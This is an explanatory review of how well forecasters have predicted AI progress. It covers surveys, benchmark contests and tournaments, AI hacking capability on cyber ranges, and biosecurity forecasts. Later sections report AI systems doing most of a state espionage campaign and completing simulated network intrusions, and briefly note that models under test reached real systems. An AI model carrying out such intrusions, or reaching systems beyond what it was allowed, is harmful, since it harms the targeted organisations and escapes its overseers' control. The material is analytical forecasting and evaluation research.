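In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer taking his conversation test would convince the judge that it was a person about 30% of the time. Researchers, journalists and amateurs have since made many predictions of when AI will be as able as a human. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether any of these forecasters were good at predicting this.

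Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year so that he could compare them. For a range he used the midpoint, for a prediction with probabilities the year given a 50% chance, and for a survey the median expert's answer. Some predictions gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI. He left those dates uncorrected because the two kinds were about equally common.

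Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, and as a group they were similar to non-experts' dates. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Of the 55 predictions that could be compared with the predictor's expected death, only 12 fell within five years of it, which contradicts the popular theory that experts predict AI for the end of their own lives.

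Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on judgment suggests that people become good at tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so no predictor had learned from earlier attempts to forecast when one would arrive. Many predictions were also based on the assumption that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This treats AI as needing only steady work, which people forecast fairly well, without showing that it doesn't also need new ideas, which they forecast badly.

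The clustering at about 20 years is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it may seem. Two-thirds of the experts chose some other distance, and giving the same distance every year can be perfectly consistent. Someone who thinks that AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance r of arriving in any given year will always expect the same wait. For a median wait of 20 years,

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.5, so r = 3.4%.

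Each decade without human-level AI was a reason to lower r, unless research had brought the goal closer. Some predictors in the database gave no argument beyond their own feelings.

The database also over-represents people who were willing to publish a date. It counts a survey of many experts as one prediction, the same as a single journalist's guess. This matters because Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database also omits sceptics who gave no date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous cases, including critiques of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

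### Scoring the 2016 survey

Surveys also collect forecasts from researchers who would not otherwise publish one. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of four surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and winning the World Series of Poker. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading lab could, within a year, build a system that does it.

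Levermore (2023) checked the experts' median forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a lab to build the system, so he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. These implied that AI would have done about nine of the 32 tasks. He judged that AI had publicly done 10, though he thought the right number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the experts had given. If they gave a task a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he counted it as 10% for the years in between. He counted anything below 10% as 10%.

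| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The score follows from these counts:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

The experts did somewhat better than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29). This suggests they had the overall pace about right.

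The experts were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 28% chance, based only on their expectation of about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Their detailed answers barely improved on that, although the rounding counts against them. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that the order they gave contained some information, though he tried only one shuffle.

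Most of the 0.21 comes from six tasks that AI did despite a rounded forecast of 10%. Five of them involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Of the seven tasks forecast at 50%, AI had not done four: three video-game challenges and folding laundry. Researchers therefore expected progress too late in language and coding and too soon in games and robotics, and these errors offset each other in the total.

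The score also depends on a few debatable judgments. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander graded the same survey in 2023 and counted writing a high-school history essay as done, though Levermore had not. Counting it would raise the score to 0.24. Alexander was inconsistent about two other tasks, transcribing speech and rebuilding a scene from video, which he listed as done when grading the 2016 survey but not done when grading the 2022 one. If neither had been done, Levermore's score would fall to 0.16.

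### The same questions six years later

Alexander concluded that the 2016 experts had been remarkably accurate, with six dates too early and six too late. He then looked at AI Impacts' second survey, from the summer of 2022, which repeated the questions word for word. By the time he graded that survey, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks, all sooner than the median researcher had expected. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

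Some of these tasks had already been done when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved. That assumption can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which the judges ruled ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

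The comparison between the two surveys is still a little unfair to the second. Its earliest median date was 2024, so in 2023 none of its forecasts could yet have been shown to be too early. Grading the 2016 survey in 2023 also made its long-range forecasts look better than they do now. Its median date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, was 2051. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is a different competition, for school students, but 2051 now looks much too late.

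Alexander suspects that many researchers answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for a task that sounds easy and decades for one that sounds hard. If so, the dates they predict would get later as time passed. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between not moving and moving the full six years. People who answer this way will look accurate if they happen to be asked the right number of years before a breakthrough.

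AI Impacts also asks about high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, gives the median dates.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
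| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Over eight years, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier, so the remaining wait shrank by 27 years. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to account for the evidence, but three is a small number, and the respondents also changed. The 2024 survey invited people who had published at any of six venues, whereas the first two surveys used only two conferences.

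AI Impacts also took until September 2026 to publish the latest figure, which comes from answers given in December 2024. About 10% of the people invited had replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts draws its list of invitees from venues where those companies now publish less.

### A contest on two benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting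 one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |

The forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such a high score by then, but AI reached it three years early.

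Nearly all of the error on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time the question closed. If Google had published it a month later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, so the measured error depended heavily on the publication date. Even so, the forecasters were wrong to put almost no probability on a jump of that size.

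The forecasters may have been less overconfident than they looked, because the platform limited how wide a forecast could be. One participant thought that without the limit, there was a 40% chance his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found more mixed results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and GPT-4 held the record on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had done reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. The public forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his.

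*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. The evidence for that is thin, because Steinhardt judged experts differently in the two years. In the first year he relied on hallway conversations, and in the second he used written probabilities from people with a small financial incentive to be accurate. The improvement may have come from asking for forecasts more carefully, or from differences between experts who agree to register a forecast and those who don't, rather than from researchers learning from their mistakes.

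His own explanation of the MATH result was only partly right. He had foreseen larger models and better step-by-step reasoning but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. The forecast came out well partly because some of his errors cancelled out.

People disagreed about what counted even when the question was precise and numerical. Soon after the second closing date, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. A reader asked why such results should not count in a similar question on Metaculus. Another commenter replied that the questions assumed no calculator, since a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. That restriction is sensible, but a security forecaster would probably want the score with code allowed, since an attacker's AI can run code.

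### Experts against superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered the same forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

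The institute highlights four AI results that were better than most participants expected: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuALITY, and gold at the Olympiad.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
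| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, though they too considered each result less likely than not. The superforecasters did worse partly because they missed recent news, and knowing about one paper evidently helped more here than a record of success in geopolitical tournaments. In the tournament's initial stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, five points above what Minerva reached that same summer. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The experts' final median was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%.

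Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The participants underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting every technology forecast towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made these two less accurate.

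Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both rules. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A panel therefore needs a good reason to depart from a usable trend when one exists.

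Forecasters have done better on some newer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in AI Digest's survey on 2025 progress was close to the result on most benchmarks, except the hacking test Cybench.

### Dates that passed unmet

People have also expected too much too soon. Most of the 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database date from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed, but there are more recent examples. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hall's 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. In 2021, the best language models scored 6.9% on MATH.

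Some failed forecasts from the 2016 survey of AI researchers are easier to grade. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of being able to do each of the five tasks below by 2023, but Alexander judged that year that it could not yet do any of them.

| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 |
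| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 |

In the six years between the surveys, these dates moved later by about five years on average, so the expected wait shrank by only about a year. In the first survey, researchers were 90% sure that AI would succeed by 2022 at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down structures with a catapult. In the second, they again expected AI to manage it before any of the other tasks.

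Phone banking is the closest of the five to a forecast of job replacement. Researchers expected AI to handle it well before it could write Python programs, but AI could write Python programs first. The researchers seem to have judged difficulty by how much training a human needs, which is a poor guide to what is hard for AI.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2138 to 2164, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved two years earlier. The two questions are nearly the same, and their wording accounts for part of the difference. By December 2024 the date for all occupations had moved 66 years earlier, to 2098, as Portfolio reports. No occupation-by-occupation evidence explains either change, so the forecast gives almost no indication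 of when machines will reach this point.

Moving a date later, as AI Futures did during 2025, can also be a sensible response to evidence. It is a problem mainly when the date moves later as fast as time passes, because the forecast will then never be tested. A missed deadline also doesn't prove that an ability is far away. In 2022, AI learned to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, only a year after the researchers' median date.

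### Why the record is hard to read

A list of graded forecasts usually contains less evidence than its length suggests, because one surprise can make many answers wrong together. The four AI results in the tournament are a good example. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four happening was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. The same calculation gives about 1 in 500 for the experts. On those figures the superforecasters look hopelessly miscalibrated.

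But the results were closely related, since better language models were likely to improve all of them. If the four had been linked as strongly as possible, the chance of all four would have equalled that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Those are still bad misses, but a reasonable forecaster will occasionally make one that large. The right probability lies somewhere between those for no link and the strongest possible link, and nobody knows how strongly the forecasters thought the results were linked.

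Forecasters in the 2022 survey, the first two years of Steinhardt's contest and the tournament all underestimated the same advance in language models, so their errors are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. These records can't show whether forecasters would also be too cautious about the next advance, or whether there will be one.

Grading forecasts early also introduces bias. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Their forecasts could be scored in 2025 only because AI had done it by then. Otherwise the question would have stayed open, and a forecast of 2028 would have gone ungraded. Questions about when something will happen are therefore scored sooner when progress is fast, which makes forecasters look too cautious. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those on MATH, do not have this problem. Early grading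 can also make forecasters look too optimistic about the pace of progress. By 2012, a prediction of human-level AI for 1990 had failed, but one for 2040 could not have, so every clear failure in Armstrong and Sotala's database was a prediction of too early a date.

Graders also choose which questions to include, and they can't score many of those because the answers are ambiguous. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had an unambiguous answer. The other 42 may differ, for instance by covering longer periods or abilities that are harder to define, and questions of that kind matter most in security.

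It is unclear whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Their advantage was 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. AI may be less predictable, but the site's AI questions may also be harder, or its users may know less about AI than about politics.

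Finally, accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term. The tournament allowed a partial check, because the same people forecast both MATH scores for 2024 and the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so a planner can't settle the long-run disagreement by following whoever has the best short-run score.

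The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

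## Did forecasters foresee the advance in AI hacking?

Years before language models could break into anything, security researchers expected AI to help attackers. Most also expected it to fall well short of running a whole attack, and for a few years they were right. The clearer forecasting errors came in 2025 and 2026, when AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, first at hacking contests and then at complete simulated intrusions.

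### What security researchers expected before ChatGPT

Early forecasts tended to set a short deadline without defining the event. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a survey of attendees at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of whom expected attackers to use AI within the next 12 months. At that time, the only publicly disclosed attacks using AI were experiments by researchers trying to improve security. In 2020 the research firm Forrester surveyed 102 cybersecurity organisations, and 49% expected offensive AI to appear within the next 12 months. Both forecasts are hard to check, because attackers who use machine learning to choose victims have no reason to announce it.

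The Forrester figure comes from *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2021), in which Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues assessed the threat more carefully. They searched the research literature for ways AI could help an attacker, found 33, and asked experts from companies and universities to rate them. The experts rated exploit development, social engineering (tricking people) and information gathering as the most threatening, and automated movement through a victim's network as one of the lesser threats.

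Mirsky and colleagues then gave their own outlook on a question they had not asked the experts. Over the next few years, they expected AI to help mainly at the start of an attack, when attackers research the target and prepare tools, and at the very end, for example with tampering with records. They thought it unlikely that malicious software would soon find its own way through something as complex as an organisation's network. Mirsky and colleagues (2023) repeated this outlook in the journal version, which reports 35 participants, and added that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. Their manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

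*The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022), a report from the Finnish communications agency Traficom, made a slightly bolder forecast. It found that AI could so far improve only a few of the things attackers do, but predicted that it would improve many more in the near future, partly through automation.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, compared Mirsky and colleagues' predictions with the first two years of hacking with language models and found that those about social engineering, exploit development and information gathering had come true. Attackers were using language models to speed up familiar work, not to create new methods. In academic research, however, AI was already moving into the middle stages of an attack. The first academic prototype in the review, from July 2023, attacked a single vulnerable machine. By February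 2025, researchers had prototypes that attacked networks of many machines, though results varied between runs.

If "the next few years" meant until 2024, Mirsky and colleagues were right about real attacks. But the reasons they gave in 2021 would soon stop applying, so a reader who accepted those reasons could have trusted the forecast for too long. Mirsky and colleagues had argued that AI could not learn new tasks on its own, that attackers lacked the inside information needed to train a model for a particular network, and that defenders would notice a large model running on their machines. A general-purpose language model avoids all three problems. Its training already covers a great deal about hacking, much of that material applies from one company to the next, and the model can run on its provider's computers while sending commands to the target. Happe and Cito cite an estimate that over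 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their users with the same Microsoft product.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024 there were tests with scores, so forecasters could make numerical predictions. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers recruited them through posts on X, a mailing list and their own networks.

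These people expected fast progress. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. If this group underestimated progress, more typical experts would probably have underestimated it by more.

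Respondents forecast the best score any AI would achieve on each of five tests by the end of 2025. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result.

| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
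| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure.

The median forecast for Cybench was off by 20 points, the largest miss among the four tests scored in percentages, while the RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right. The respondents' ranges for Cybench did less badly than the median. Of the 130 ranges, 39 missed the result, compared with the roughly 26 expected if respondents had been well calibrated.

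Epoch AI's analyst read a few dozen respondents' explanations and guessed at two reasons for the miss. Many respondents had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The argument about scrutiny has some merit, because the question was about published scores. By May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for OpenAI's o3, although OpenAI had reported that the model solved 58% of the company's own professional-level hacking tasks, up from 23% for o1. A forecaster who expected developers not to publish scores could have been right about OpenAI, which had the best-known models, and still gotten the question wrong, because one report from any developer was enough to settle it. Anthropic settled it by reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved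 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted. Anthropic had left out one of the test's 40 tasks, which changes the score by at most about two points.

Respondents also started from an old score, a simpler problem that neither of Epoch AI's reasons covers. The survey listed 35% as the best result so far, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points from the stated score. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the miss, though nobody knows whether respondents would have reasoned that way.

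Trend projection did about as badly as the respondents. Pimpale and colleagues projected 66% for January 2026 even with the best set-up. Some people did foresee the result. In a table for *AI 2027*, Dean forecast 80% for December 2025, though with ten attempts allowed per task. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the staff who agreed to be named predicted Cybench particularly well compared with other respondents. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the whole survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath.

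The median respondent overestimated progress in software repair and underestimated it in hacking, although both depend heavily on reading and writing code. Some respondents had argued that reasoning models were especially well suited to coding tasks. The same argument applied to hacking contests, where a program can also check the answer automatically, but the median forecast for Cybench barely reflected it.

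### Scoring three forecasts about OpenAI's ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The questions used the company's 2023 framework, which had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
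| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle that question. The other three give a Brier score of

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.26,

which is about what someone would get by always saying 50%.

That sounds like a failure, but three questions can't show much. Suppose the three probabilities were exactly right, so that events like these really do happen 60%, 30% and 65% of the time. The expected squared error on a question with probability p is then p(1 − p), and the expected Brier score is

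(0.24 + 0.21 + 0.23) / 3 = 0.23.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore expect to do only slightly better than the respondents did. If the questions were unrelated, luck would typically move the score by about 0.08 in either direction, more than twice the gap between 0.23 and 0.26. The same forecasts could have scored from 0.12 to 0.42, depending on how the three questions came out.

The score also depends on a judgment about one question. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they would have to mark the biological and chemical question as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new framework tracked those risks differently. The final results count it as a "yes". Without it the score is 0.14, which looks rather good. (The forecast for biology was low partly because respondents doubted that AI could help non-experts much.)

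The three questions were not independent either, because one company set all three ratings and a single strong model could raise several of them. The cybersecurity question was also a modest test of foresight. OpenAI's Deep Research reached Medium within three months of the survey's close, before the framework changed in April. The survey didn't ask about High or Critical ratings in cybersecurity, so a respondent who was confident that a model would reach Medium in 2025 may not have foreseen that OpenAI would rate one Critical in September 2026.

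### Why a complete attack can seem to arrive suddenly

A contest task mostly tests one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to carry out many steps in order. AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI can do this. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

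Until April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version was not a new model release, so a forecaster who watched only release dates would have missed any improvement.

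Going from no successes to six in ten within about a month or so looks like a leap. A much smaller improvement can produce it. If one failure ends the attempt, the chances of the steps multiply, as in Murray and colleagues' threat model. With independent steps and the same chance r of success at each, the chance of completing the attack is

P = r³²

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
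|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% success at each step has halved its error rate, but ten attempts at the whole attack would probably all fail both before and after the improvement. If the error rate keeps halving, the model eventually completes the attack often. On this formula, completing three attempts in ten requires about 96.3% success at each step, and completing six in ten requires 98.4%. A forecaster who counts only completed attacks would therefore miss the early progress and later see a sudden increase.

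AISI's average step counts gave more warning than its counts of completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. That solid gain looks much less dramatic than the change from no completed attacks to three.

The same averages suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that gets through 16 steps on average would have a success rate of about 95.3% at each one and would complete the attack 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 failed to complete it in all ten attempts. That would happen about 9% of the time by chance, so it is only weak evidence, but results from other ranges also suggest that some steps are harder. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested models on 1,148 simulated networks and found that they were much better at breaking into a first machine than at continuing from machine to machine.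 A few difficult steps can stop every attempt until a model learns the missing skill. Most attempts then get past them, which makes progress look even more sudden than the formula implies.

Steps can also succeed or fail together because they draw on the same skill. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. If all the steps within a milestone succeeded or failed together, and the milestones were independent of each other, the model could complete the attack 30% of the time by passing each milestone 87% of the time, a much lower standard than 96% at every step.

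The most important assumption for real attacks is that one failure ends the attempt. On AISI's ranges, a failed command uses only some of the model's large token budget. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a step on each try, regardless of earlier failures.

- With one try per step, it completes the attack 0.1% of the time.
- With two tries, its success rate per step is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and it completes the attack 27% of the time.
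- With three tries, its success rate per step is 99.2%, and it completes the attack 77% of the time.

The model is equally skilled in all three cases. An alarm that stops the intruder after one mistake would therefore make a large difference, but setting one off carries no penalty on AISI's undefended ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which includes eight simulated business networks with 156 internal machines, found that AI systems completed a fair share of its attack tasks, but that they also fell for decoys and left warning signs for defenders, and their results varied between runs.

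### AI-run attacks in the real world

An attacker can use a model that can't complete every step, because a person can help with the difficult ones. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at 29 of the 32 steps and half the time at the other three. Alone, it completes the attack about 9% of the time. If an expert reliably does those three steps, the attack succeeds 75% of the time, and the model still does more than nine-tenths of the steps.

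This may be why AI did most of the work in a real campaign before any model had completed AISI's range alone. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out an estimated 80–90% of an espionage campaign, including exploring targets, exploiting them and extracting data. The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes it as the first publicly known case of its kind. The estimate doesn't measure how much the campaign depended on the decisions people still made.

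Specialists had little warning. According to Happe and Cito's summary, OpenAI's June 2025 abuse report found that attackers were starting to *research* hacking driven by language models. On 7 November, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th among 368 active teams in a leading hacking contest, just behind the team ranked third in the world. But the paper also said that AI "cannot yet conduct full cyber operations autonomously" and still needed human guidance to join separate exploits into a campaign. Anthropic's disclosure that same month doesn't quite contradict this, since people remained involved, but a reader of the paper would probably not have guessed that AI could already do most of a state's espionage campaign. Attackers' methods become public only when somebody discovers and reports them, so forecasters often start from outdated information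 about current capabilities, as the respondents to the AI Digest survey did with Cybench.

The forecasters were right about disruption, which is a different outcome from espionage. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. It opened on 19 December 2025 and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. The crowd's last forecast was a 4% probability, and the question resolved "no".

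The Brier score for that last forecast is 0.04² = 0.0016, which is close to perfect but not very impressive, because by then forecasters could see that nothing had happened and that almost no time remained. The forecasts from December and January are a better test of foresight because they covered the full six months.

The "no" is also weaker evidence about AI-enabled attacks than the title suggests. The threshold for AI involvement was low: a phishing message written by AI could have been enough if credible reports called the attack "AI-assisted". The other conditions ruled out more attacks. Before the deadline, an attack had to disrupt operations, for example by cutting off a service for two hours or causing losses above $1 million, and a government, security firm or similar body had to attribute it to a state-linked group. Attacks by criminals didn't count, nor did pure espionage, so a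 repeat of the campaign that Anthropic disclosed would not have changed the answer.

The question also counted only attacks on G20 countries. Its background section reports 4,315 Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure in 2024, but Ukraine is not in the G20, so even a long AI-assisted blackout there would have left the answer at "no". The same section cites an October 2025 survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Both figures can be correct, because the survey let organisations decide for themselves what an AI-powered attack was, and most attacks disrupt nothing. Models under test also reached real systems during 2026, but the question would not have counted these incidents because no state had directed the models.

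## Why did forecasts about AI and biological weapons miss in both directions?

Forecasters mostly expected AI to improve at hacking more slowly than it did. They made the same mistake about a written test of biology laboratory know-how, but later greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o3 was among the models in both cases, so differences between models can't fully explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

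### A test result expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey the institute ran between December 2024 and February 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

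The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute then listed 13 things AI might be able to do and asked how the risk would change if tests in early 2026 showed that it could do each one. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

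Questions on this test describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

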